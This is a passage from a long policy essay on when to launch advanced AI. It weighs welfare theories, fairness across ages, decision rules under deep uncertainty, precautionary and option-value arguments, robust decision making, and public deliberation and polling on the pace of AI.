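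Compensation is also limited when lives are at stake. Governments could tax AI profits to support people who lose their jobs, but they couldn't compensate a patient who died during a pause, or anyone if a failed launch killed everyone.

### Difficulties of measuring welfare

Suppose the members of group 1 describe their lives in more extreme terms than everyone else, so that all their figures should be halved. The totals become 17 for A, 20.5 for B and 20 for C, and B overtakes C. The majority votes stay the same because each group still ranks the futures in the same order. Arrow doubted that adding one person's welfare to another's made sense at all, but people often make rough comparisons, for example when they agree that a burst appendix is worse than someone else's headache. Such comparisons can support a judgement between futures whose totals are far apart, though they may be too crude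 to separate 20.5 from 20.

People also disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied preferences, or goods such as friendship and knowledge. For example, an AI companion that keeps a lonely man cheerful but leads him to stop seeing his friends improves his experiences but damages his friendships. Adler's framework works with any of these theories, as long as the theory allows welfare comparisons between people.

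*What is the general Welfare* (Manski 2025) criticises economists for often simplifying utilitarian analysis by assuming that everyone wants the same things and cares only about themselves. People's preferences differ, and many care about what kind of society they live in. Bostrom's basic timing model makes a similar simplification by measuring success in years of life.

A new technology can also change the preferences by which people judge it. Most people today might rather do paid work than live on an income from AI. If machines took over their jobs, their children might grow up valuing leisure and pitying anyone who had to work. People in a world without advanced AI might be equally glad to have kept their jobs. The people in each future would then prefer their own, so asking them would not settle which future to choose.

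Using today's preferences seems natural because today's people have to decide, but those preferences may rest on ignorance of what the new life would be like. Future preferences are better informed, but a company whose AI systems had shaped them could claim success simply because its customers were content. One partial answer is to give more weight to conditions that people with almost any tastes value, such as being healthy and not being poor.

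Some values may not be comparable on any scale. Suppose one future gives people 20 more years of life, and another leaves them more control over how their country is run. Someone might judge that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, adding one healthy month to the longer lives would make that future better. Many people would still judge that neither is better, so for them the futures are neither equal nor ranked.

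Even one person's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose someone judges futures by health, freedom and equality, and prefers whichever of two futures does better on at least two of these criteria. If the order is A, B, C for health, B, C, A for freedom and C, A, B for equality, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kenneth May used this kind of reasoning in 1954 to explain why people's preferences are sometimes cyclic. Susan Hurley objected that Arrow's theorem doesn't carry over to such cases. She argued that a voting rule has to work for any rankings because people can change their minds, but there is only one way to rank the same futures by equality.

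### Who gains from an earlier AGI

Bostrom's timing model gave one best date for the population as a whole, but he points out that the best date differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a risky launch, and the old and ill may not live to see a safer one. Waiting does less harm to people who are young, healthy and comfortable.

The best time to launch can differ widely from person to person. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work reduces it at a rate of 0.1 a year. Under Bostrom's waiting rule, someone with an average of eight years left would do best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. If the launch came after ten years, the older person would have a 29 per cent chance of living to see it, compared with 85 per cent for the younger one. The model assumes a constant death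 rate, so it probably understates how long the younger person should want to wait.

*Possible divergence in AGI risk tolerance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a starker choice between AGI today with a 50 per cent risk of extinction and AGI in 70 years with a 1 per cent risk. A selfish 55-year-old might choose AGI today, because they would have to live to 125 to benefit from the safer option.

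If everyone voted on the date purely to extend their own life, Bostrom's basic model would produce no cycle. Each person's life expectancy rises with delay up to their best date and falls afterwards, so the median voter's favourite date would win. The world's median age is in the early thirties, although the median voter would be older because children can't vote. An 85-year-old, who has the most to lose from delay, would probably be outvoted.

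Bostrom argues that a prioritarian should want AGI sooner than a utilitarian would. The old, ill and poor are worse off, so a prioritarian gives extra weight to their interest in an earlier launch. On average, people in poor countries have fewer years left in which to wait, even though those countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest.

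The argument depends on how we judge whether the old are worse off than the young. The old are worse off if we count the years people have left, but the young are worse off if we count the years they have already had, which gives a prioritarian more reason to wait. Bostrom rejects the second measure using an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely for having lived less so far.

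He thinks total lifespan is a more plausible measure. In rich countries, people around 80 may have the shortest expected total lifespans. Younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will. This again gives more weight to older people and favours an earlier launch. In poor countries the result is less clear because many children die very young.

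Research on ordinary safety policy reaches a different conclusion about age. In *Fair Innings*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues used American survival and income data to simulate the value of reducing people's risk of death. When they gave moderate priority to the worse off, reducing the risk for young people had the most value, and income made no difference. Ferranna, Hammitt and Adler explain that the young are among the worst off when welfare is measured over a whole lifetime.

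Part of the conflict is over whether to consider expected or actual lifetimes, a question that The Regulatory Review's *Beyond Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012) raises about prioritarian policy in general. A 10-year-old and an 80-year-old in a rich country might both expect to reach about 90, but if a failed launch kills them both tomorrow, one will have lived 10 years and the other 80. A prioritarian who considers actual lifetimes would see the child's death as a much greater loss, which is a reason to avoid a risky launch. Young children would also die during a delay, since nearly five million under five die each year, but most of those who die would be old.

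The case for helping the poor through speed also depends on whether they would get the benefits. A commenter on *The costs of caution* asks why companies that own AGI would look after poor and sick people, when many such people already go without existing cures because they can't pay. A successful launch might help the rich first, even though a failed one would kill both rich and poor. If new treatments took 20 years to reach a poor country, someone there who could expect to live 30 more years would have only about an even chance of surviving to receive them. That person might reasonably prefer a safer launch, or a guarantee of access before any launch.

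### The "full cup" view of lifespan

Another view of lifespan, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, gives a strong reason to wait. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little to how well someone's life has gone.

If this is right, most of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model have little value. A 20-year-old who would otherwise live to 70 has 50 valuable years to lose in a failed launch and few to gain from a successful one. An 80-year-old has had a full life and has little at stake either way. Prioritarians would then give more weight to the young, who can't be sure of reaching 70. The view doesn't rule out a launch, since AI could still improve lives without extending them, but it supports waiting until the risk is much lower.

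Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. If AI could restore people's health and keep their friends alive too, he sees no reason why another year should stop being valuable at 70. Many old people also disagree with the view. In one study, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their next year they would trade for perfect health during what was left of it. Over two thirds would part with a month or less. The people making decisions on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live.

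The study is good evidence that years after 70 are valuable to the people living them, but weaker evidence about fairness. An 85-year-old may love being alive and still believe that a child should have the chance to reach 85 first. Bostrom notes that this idea, which philosophers call "fair innings", is separate from the full cup view. If living to 500 became normal, everyone's fair share of years would rise, but under the full cup view a life would still be full at 70.

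### Acting without a complete ranking

A decision-maker can rule out some futures without settling any of these disputes. Suppose a future D gave every group 2. It would be worse than B for everyone, so no one following a reasonable rule would choose it. Among the other three futures, B ranks second by total and by median, and is best for the worst-off group. Someone unsure which of these criteria is right might choose B because it is never last.

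Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest looking for changes that people with many different outlooks can support. They call this a "vector field" approach. A vector field attaches an arrow to every point, as a weather map shows the wind at each place. In their approach, each point is a moral or political outlook, and the arrow shows how people who hold it should change their priorities if superintelligence is coming.

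Economic equality is their example. The approach is to work out how much more or less each person should care about it in a world with superintelligence, without settling their disagreement over how much a government should care about it today. Suppose one person gives equality a weight of 2 out of 10 and another gives it 7. If AI might create enormous wealth while leaving most people without paid work, both might add 1. They would still be far apart, at 3 and 8, but both would have a new reason to support giving the public a share of AI profits.

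The approach works only if superintelligence's implications for different outlooks follow some pattern. If they were unrelated, there would be nothing to agree on. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, the prospect of superintelligence might give the United States and China each a stronger reason to harm the other, but neither would want both to do so.

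The recommendations fall under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Several of the efficiency recommendations concern pace: more effort should go into safety, governments should get better at preventing dangerous races, and humanity should eventually obtain the benefits of superintelligence, preferably soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of them. The relative weight of "eventually" and "soon enough" depends on a person's values, so the approach can't determine when to launch superintelligence.

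It can still identify measures that people with different preferred dates would support. In the earlier example, the older person had eight years left and the younger had 60. If safety work reduced the launch risk at a rate of 0.5 a year instead of 0.1, the older person's best wait would rise from zero to 1.8 years, and the younger person's would fall from 13 years to 5.6. With launch at each person's best date, life expectancy would rise from 700 years to about 890 for the older person and from about 985 to 1,240 for the younger. Both would gain from faster safety work, and their preferred dates would be closer together.

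A guarantee that new treatments will reach poor countries quickly could also win support from both sides. It would strengthen the case for an early launch, because more of the people who bear the risk would share the benefits. People who want to wait could support it because they would want the benefits shared whenever the launch came.

People who agree on a direction can still disagree about how far to go. Outside testing of frontier models makes a launch safer but takes time. Someone with eight years left to live might welcome three months of tests but oppose three years of them, while someone with 60 years left might support either.

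## Choosing when forecasts cannot be trusted

The calculations so far all depend on uncertain estimates, such as how quickly safety work lowers the risk of a launch. People who have to choose anyway need a method that still works when the estimates are poor.

### Degrees of ignorance

Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on which outcomes are possible. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a scale that starts with cases where people know the odds, as at a roulette table. Further down, people can list the outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Further still, they know they don't understand how the outcomes come about. At the bottom, they don't know what they are missing, just as the chemists who developed CFCs didn't know to consider the ozone layer.

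A decision about AI involves several of these levels of uncertainty at once. Statisticians know roughly how many people will die of disease next year. Diplomats can list the ways China might respond to a proposed pause but can't give reliable odds. A superintelligence might behave in ways that nobody has thought of.

### The problem of cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that ignorance of the distant future threatens any attempt to judge actions by their consequences. Suppose a doctor many centuries ago saved a pregnant woman's life and, though the doctor could not have known it, one of her descendants was Hitler. Everything people do has a long chain of such effects, and the distant ones may be far larger than any they can foresee.

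Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, affecting which children they conceive and then everything those children and their descendants do. The good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total is on average about 80 units from zero. With a million effects, it is about 800 units from zero.

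Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her at the kerb, and nobody has any reason to think either choice is more likely to do so. These possibilities make no difference to the expected value, so we can choose based on the foreseeable benefit.

Lenman argues that we can't infer that two outcomes are equally likely just because we have no reason to think one more likely, since this reasoning can lead to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the chance that it is red is one half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that the inference is sound in some cases, such as deciding whether to help an old lady, because every story about what might follow from helping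 her has an exact counterpart about not helping her.

Greaves takes more seriously another kind of case, in which people have particular reasons to expect good distant effects from an act, particular reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, bednets save children from malaria and may also make the population larger. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad, and the two sets of arguments are not symmetrical.

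Greaves points out that governments face this problem in any large policy decision. A long pause in AI is a clear example, since it could make later irreversible decisions better or worse.

In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) replies to Lenman that people can know some patterns of action tend to turn out better, even if they can't trace the effects of a single act. This helps most where people have a record to learn from, as they do with testing medicines before selling them. It helps less with deciding when to launch a superintelligence, which no one has had to do before.

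Anthony DiGiovanni defends a strong version of the cluelessness argument in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Cluelessness*. He argues that a rule of thumb justifies an action only if people have reason to think the rule tracks the action's total consequences. He also denies that unknown effects cancel out, because each effect people discover should change their guesses about those still unknown.

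Some readers object that this makes no practical difference. They say that if people are clueless, no other action is better either, so they may as well do what seemed best before. DiGiovanni responds that the argument from cluelessness undermines only the attempt to do what is best for everyone, everywhere and for all time, and that people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

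The argument most weakens calculations like Bostrom's from 2003, in which a tiny change in risk outweighs everything else. It does much less to weaken claims about the next few decades, such as claims about whether inspectors could find hidden chips, because people can test those.

### How the choice depends on the rule

Even people who agree on the possible outcomes can disagree about how to choose between them. Suppose the danger from AI is either low or high, and each course turns out as follows (the numbers are invented):

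| Course | Danger low | Danger high | Expected value at a 10% chance of high danger | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going fast | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 60 |
| Pacing | 90 | 50 | 86 | 50 | 10 |
| Long pause | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Going fast has the highest expected value, 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Pacing comes second with 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86. The long pause yields 60 either way, so it has the best worst case.

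Regret is the difference between what the best course would have yielded and what the chosen course yields. If the danger is low, going fast would have been best, so the regret is 10 for pacing and 40 for the pause. If the danger is high, the pause would have been best, so the regret is 60 for going fast and 10 for pacing. The minimax regret rule is to choose the course whose largest regret is smallest, which here is pacing.

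If p is the chance of high danger, the expected value of going fast is 100 − 100p and that of pacing is 90 − 40p. Pacing is the best choice when p is between one sixth, or about 17 per cent, and 75 per cent, above which the long pause is better. Two people who put the chance of high danger at 20 and 70 per cent would therefore both choose pacing, but someone who put it at 10 per cent would choose to go fast.

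The payoffs matter as much as the probability. With a 10 per cent chance of high danger, pacing is better than going fast if the payoff from going fast in a dangerous world is below −40 instead of 0. If that payoff is −1,000, because extinction is so much worse than anything else, pacing is better even when the chance of high danger is only 1 per cent.

The case for pacing also depends on how well pacing works. If pacing had a value of only 10 in a dangerous world, it would never have the highest expected value, and the minimax regret rule would select the long pause. Similarly, if cheating reduced the long pause's value in a dangerous world to 45, pacing would have the best worst case.

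Harsanyi's objection to maximin applies here too, because choosing by the worst case would lead to the long pause even if the chance of high danger were one in a million. Minimax regret has a stranger flaw, which is that adding an option can change the choice between existing ones. Suppose somebody proposes an emergency defence programme that yields 30 if the danger is low and 110 if it is high. The largest regrets become 110 for going fast, 60 for pacing, 50 for the pause and 70 for the new programme. The rule now leads to the pause instead of pacing, although neither option's payoffs have changed.

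Expected value avoids these problems but requires a probability. Greaves considers using a range instead. If the chance of high danger lies somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent, pacing beats the long pause throughout the range, so people can rule out the pause. They can't rank pacing against going fast, because which of the two is better changes at 17 per cent.

Greaves discusses a lenient rule that would permit either of these two courses, and a strict one that would permit neither because each is worse than the other somewhere in the range. She finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate which course is permissible, and this might explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable. Some philosophers insist that a rational person should settle on a single number, though that number may be little more than a guess.

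### The precautionary and proactionary principles

Supporters of the precautionary principle want to prevent serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This leaves open which measures to take. Stricter versions of the principle forbid an activity until the people proposing it show that it is safe.

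The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He wanted to protect the freedom to innovate, place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and make them count the opportunities that restrictions would prevent.

Both principles need a baseline for measuring harm. If the baseline is today's world, with a value of 60, going fast and pacing could both leave people worse off in the payoff table, so a strict precautionary principle allows only the long pause. If the baseline is instead the future that going fast would bring, and the danger is low, pacing leaves people 10 units worse off and the pause leaves them 40 units worse off, partly because some die waiting for a cure.

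Someone who applies the principle from both baselines has to forbid all three courses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the same criticism of the precautionary principle in general. He argues that acting and doing nothing both carry risks, so a strict version of the principle forbids both.

More's principle can lead to the same deadlock. If the baseline is free innovation, a government that wants a pause must prove that the pause is worth the lost opportunities. But a failed launch could end all later innovation, and a company that controlled the first superintelligence could shut out every rival. If those possibilities also count as restrictions, the company must prove its case before launching too. Weighing harms by their size and probability, as More wants, would break the deadlock, but people would again need probabilities they don't have.

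The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower precautionary principle. He would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad only when people lack reliable probabilities, face unacceptable outcomes, and care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees. AI may well meet the first two conditions, but people with fatal illnesses care a great deal about gains that a long pause would deny them.

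### Keeping an irreversible choice open

Economists have a more exact argument for caution. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people undervalue waiting if they ignore what they could learn before making an irreversible choice. A developer who leaves a wild valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but nobody can easily restore the valley after flooding it.

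Suppose launching a superintelligence yields 100 if the danger is low and 0 if it is high, and never launching yields 60. The chance of high danger is 30 per cent. If people must decide now, once and for all, launching is better, with an expected value of 70.

Now suppose they can learn how high the danger is by waiting one period, which lowers their payoff by 10. If the danger is low, they launch and get 90. If it is high, they don't launch and get 50. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78, which is 8 more than launching immediately.

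These payoffs match those for pacing in the table, so pacing can be a way to learn before an irreversible decision. Waiting would be worth 88 if it did not reduce the payoff by 10, so the information is worth 18. If the chance of high danger were only 10 per cent, the information would be worth 6, less than the 10 lost by waiting.

Waiting is also less valuable when people learn less from it. Suppose the delay brings a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, and people launch only if the system passes. The expected value of waiting then falls to 68.8, slightly below the 70 from launching immediately. A test that was right 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 73.4.

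Delay can also remove options. If a careful developer waits, a careless rival may launch first, whatever the test would have shown. In the example with perfect information, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of a rival launching first exceeds about 44 per cent. A developer might also lose the lead that allowed it to take precautions, and governments might lose the ability to find the chips needed for a dangerous system.

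Arrow and Fisher's argument is strongest when one choice is final and the other keeps every option open. With AI, both launching and waiting can rule out something people may later want, and waiting is irreversible for people who die during the delay.

### Testing plans against many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for planning without agreed probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in 2003 and called it robust decision making. They looked for plans that do well enough in many different futures, rather than the best plan for the most likely one. RAND's *Water Planning For the Uncertain Future* describes the steps:

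1. Officials and other interested people agree on the goals, the available actions, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. Analysts simulate each plan in many futures, each with different assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions in which a plan fails.
4. Officials compare what the plans achieve and what they cost.
5. They use the results to improve the plans and test them against new futures, repeating the steps as necessary.

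The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used this method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. They combined different assumptions about the river's flow, demand for water and the operation of dams into 23,508 futures, and simulated the river month by month up to 2060. Under existing management, the downstream states were at risk if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year overall and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. This gave officials specific conditions to watch for, even though nobody could say how likely they were.

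The analysts also tested adaptive plans. Whenever reservoir levels or recent flows fell too low, the simulated managers started the next project on a list, such as a desalination plant or a water recycling scheme. In later tests, managers who added nothing did badly in dry futures, while those who carried out every project overspent in wet ones. Managers who followed the adaptive plans reduced both problems but still invested too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

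Better information about the trade-offs did not produce a political agreement. The Bureau of Reclamation used methods of this kind again in its January 2026 draft plan for the river, and in July it chose a flexible framework for the years up to 2036 (*Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, 2026). The seven states had still not agreed on how to manage the river, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Reclamation Releases Final EIS for Colorado River*.

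The method may also bring probabilities back in without anyone noticing. If the simulated futures are not equally likely, a plan that succeeds in 90 per cent of them is not necessarily safer than one that succeeds in 60 per cent. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this concern but think it may be answerable.

They also compare robust decision making to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Each future counts as a voter and votes for every plan that turns out well enough in it. Somebody still has to decide what counts as well enough, and that choice can change the result. In the payoff table, pacing and the long pause each get two votes if the standard is 50, but only the pause gets two if it is 55.

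AI is much harder to simulate than a river, which hydrologists have measured for about a century. Running thousands of variations of a model like Gan's could show which inputs matter most, but it couldn't reveal a danger that isn't in the model.

### Whether preparing to slow down is cheap

A measure can also do well in many futures because it costs little and is useful in most of them. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, applied this idea to the AI staff letter's request for tools to slow development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommended 23 "low-regret" measures.

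One proposal is to pace AI development conditionally. Experts would decide in advance which automated AI research was too dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Until then, development could continue as before, and even afterwards it might be faster than today. The Institute for Progress does not think the current evidence justifies such a slowdown, but it worries that without preparation, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

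The payoff table shows why preparation could be worthwhile. Suppose preparing lowers every payoff by 1 unit, but lets people who are going fast slow down in time if the danger proves high, so that they get 40 instead of 0 before that deduction. With a 10 per cent chance of high danger, going fast with preparation is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 93, compared with 90 for going fast unprepared and 86 for pacing from the start. But preparation would not be worthwhile if it lowered payoffs by more than 4 units, or if the tools had less than a one in four chance of working in time.

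Several of the recommendations look cheap. The institute wants at least 84 million dollars a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, and 80 million a year for an early-warning system for new pathogens. Better testing and disease surveillance would be useful even if AI never automated its own research.

The institute also wants to develop ways for countries to check how others use their AI chips without seeing confidential data. It estimates that perhaps only 50 people in the world work on this. Without such tools, governments might have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut down whole data centres, which would pause AI development instead of pacing it.

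Other recommendations carry more risk. The institute wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and action to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It estimates that these and related measures might extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. That would give the United States more time if the danger proved high, though China might be less willing to cooperate. If the danger proved low, American companies would have lost sales and relations with China might have suffered for little benefit.

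The institute argues that a larger lead would strengthen America's negotiating position. That may be right, but the argument depends on a forecast of how China would respond, and a low-regret measure should not depend on such forecasts. The institute also wants more power stations and data centres, which could supply the computing power for a faster race.

Even the more modest measures could have hidden drawbacks. Companies might take more risks if they believed somebody could slow them down in an emergency, and a government could misuse a system for monitoring computers. The institute recognises the danger of misuse and recommends against creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

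Mowshowitz, in *AI #181*, called the recommendations "good marginal suggestions". The description fits the plans for testing and verification, which are useful first steps but don't slow anything by themselves. The plans preserve the option to slow down only if the tools are ready before dangerous systems arrive. Someone who expects the systems to arrive first has a reason to slow development now, while people build the tools.

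## Putting the alternatives before the people affected

Somebody has to decide whether to use the tools for slowing AI down, and most of the people affected have no part in that decision. Since the 1970s, governments have tried various ways of comparing the alternatives openly before committing to a technology. All of them face the same timing problem.

### Too early to know, too late to change

When a British royal commission studied motor cars in the early 1900s, one of the main complaints was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Few people imagined smog, or suburbs where nobody could manage without a car. By the time those effects were obvious, millions of people had arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

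In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer choices whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct. For example, a company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

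Laws take years to pass, which makes the dilemma worse. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before finishing the law in 2024. Legal scholars call this lag "the pacing problem", a term unrelated to pacing a technology deliberately.

In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the same mismatch in the United States. In four years, AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a single law. Amodei used the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but didn't know what form they would take, and it feared that detailed rules would miss the worst ones.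 It had learned from its own voluntary rules that requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models.

Transparency laws help people learn about a technology, but they don't keep it easy to change. While governments waited for evidence, AI companies gained investors, customers and political influence. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*.

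### Expert technology assessment

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and alternatives, made to inform a public decision. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that its members would depend less on the White House and industry for technical advice. OTA produced about 750 reports, usually in this way:

1. A congressional committee asked for a study. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, decided whether to approve it.
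2. OTA's staff recruited an advisory panel of outside experts, companies and groups that the technology would affect.
3. The staff spent a year or two gathering evidence and comparing possible policies. Panel members criticised the drafts but didn't have to agree with the result.
4. The report explained what each policy would probably achieve and cost. OTA made no recommendation and left the choice to Congress.

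In 1982 OTA compared ways of reducing oil imports, chiefly more efficient cars and synthetic fuels from coal and oil shale. Two years earlier Congress had created a Synthetic Fuels Corporation and planned to give it up to $88 billion. Congress abolished the corporation in 1985, and OTA's supporters later claimed that its work had helped save tens of billions of dollars. That is hard to verify, because oil had become cheaper by then and synthetic fuel plants might have lost support anyway. Another study's influence is easier to trace. In 1983 OTA found little evidence that lie detectors could reliably screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way.

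Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and closed OTA the next year despite its neutrality, saving about 22 million dollars a year. Critics complained that its reports often came too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and some conservatives resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence programme. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, has carried out technology assessments since 2002. Delay would be an even bigger problem with frontier AI, because a two-year study would describe models that companies had already replaced several times.

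### A legal duty to compare alternatives

OTA studied what Congress asked it to study. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in December 1969, federal agencies have to compare alternatives whether they want to or not. Before an agency takes a major action that could significantly affect the environment, it must publish an environmental impact statement. The usual steps are:

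1. The agency explains what it wants to achieve and asks the public what it should study.
2. It publishes a draft that compares its plan with other reasonable ways of achieving the purpose, and with doing nothing.
3. Citizens, companies and other agencies comment on the draft, and the agency answers them in a final statement.
4. The agency announces which alternative it has chosen and why.

People can sue an agency that fails to consider a reasonable alternative. Judges can send the decision back, but they can't make the agency choose the least harmful option.

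In 1973 a federal appeals court applied this duty to a technology that was still in development. The Atomic Energy Commission was working on breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, and argued that it was too early to assess them because nobody would sell one for more than a decade. The court ordered a statement for the whole programme anyway. It reasoned that if the commission waited until breeders were ready for the market, the government would have spent so much on them that other sources of energy would have little chance. The judges faced the Collingridge dilemma seven years before Collingridge published his book. They decided that an agency should compare alternatives when a programme starts to close them off, even if the forecasts are still poor.

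The commission published its comparison and continued with the breeder. Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant in 1983, after its estimated cost had multiplied. The statement gave critics useful information, but the cost probably did more to end the programme.

The duty is weaker in 2026 than it was ten years ago. Impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, longer than the period in which Amodei saw AI models learn to write most of his industry's code. In 2023 Congress limited the statements to two years and, for most of them, 150 pages. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study, and the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations, finalizing the withdrawal in January 2026. Agencies still have to compare alternatives, as the Bureau of Reclamation did in its July 2026 statement on the Colorado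 River.

The law covers only actions by the federal government, including permits and funding, so a private company that trains a frontier model on its own computers doesn't have to compare alternatives. Even an agency that has to write a statement can narrow the comparison by how it describes its purpose. A slowdown counts as a reasonable alternative if the purpose is to obtain the benefits of AI safely, but hardly does if the purpose is to stay ahead of China in AI.

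### Citizens' panels

Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference settled the rules for recombinant DNA largely among themselves. When Denmark considered gene technology in 1987, the Danish Board of Technology, a public body, asked people with no expertise in the subject to consider it, using a method the board called a consensus conference.

It recruited about 15 volunteers of different ages, occupations and education. They spent two weekends learning the basics, writing the questions they wanted answered and helping to choose the experts. Then, at a public conference lasting three or four days, they questioned those experts, wrote a joint report and presented it to politicians and journalists.

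The 1987 panel objected to the genetic engineering of animals, and the Danish parliament left such projects out of its first national biotechnology research programme. The panel's few volunteers had helped to hold back one branch of a technology while other research went ahead. Parliament had no obligation to listen, and later panels often had less influence. Denmark ended the board's public funding in 2011, and the board continued as an independent foundation.

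### Deliberations about AI

Fifteen volunteers are too few to represent a country. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed deliberative polling, which uses a larger, representative sample. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question competing experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how their opinions changed.

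In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India used this method to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as partners. The participants considered whether agents should handle only low-risk tasks or also medical and financial ones, and whether agents should be standardised or adapted to each culture. They were wary of high-risk tasks, but in discussion they became more open to them if users kept control, for example by approving each action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted agents to ask about a user's customs rather than guess them from location or language.

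An earlier forum on AI chatbots involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) found that participants' opinions changed significantly and that the views of chatbot users and non-users moved closer together.

Opinions can also shift because of that week's news, so the Stanford researchers sometimes survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. They did so in October 2025, when 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed rules for the algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 and 67 people.

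These forums show that ordinary people can weigh detailed choices about AI and change their minds. But none of them addressed whether companies should develop AI more slowly, so we can't infer from them which pace an informed public would choose.

### What polls leave open

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports on a survey that the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published in October. Sixty-four per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

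The answers depend on the question. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected the exact wording of five polls from 2026:

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI | 59% too quick |
| CBS News/YouGov, mid-September | What companies should do about the speed of research and development | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
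| Quinnipiac, late September | What companies should do until somebody can evaluate the safety of powerful systems | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
| AP-NORC, late September | The development of AI technology | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov, early October | The advance of AI | 71% too quick |

Support for stopping was two and a half times as high in the Quinnipiac poll as in the CBS poll, although they were only about a week apart. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to stop and a condition for starting again, while CBS asked only about stopping development. The Fox question was about how quickly people are adopting AI, and adoption could slow while frontier development continued at full speed.

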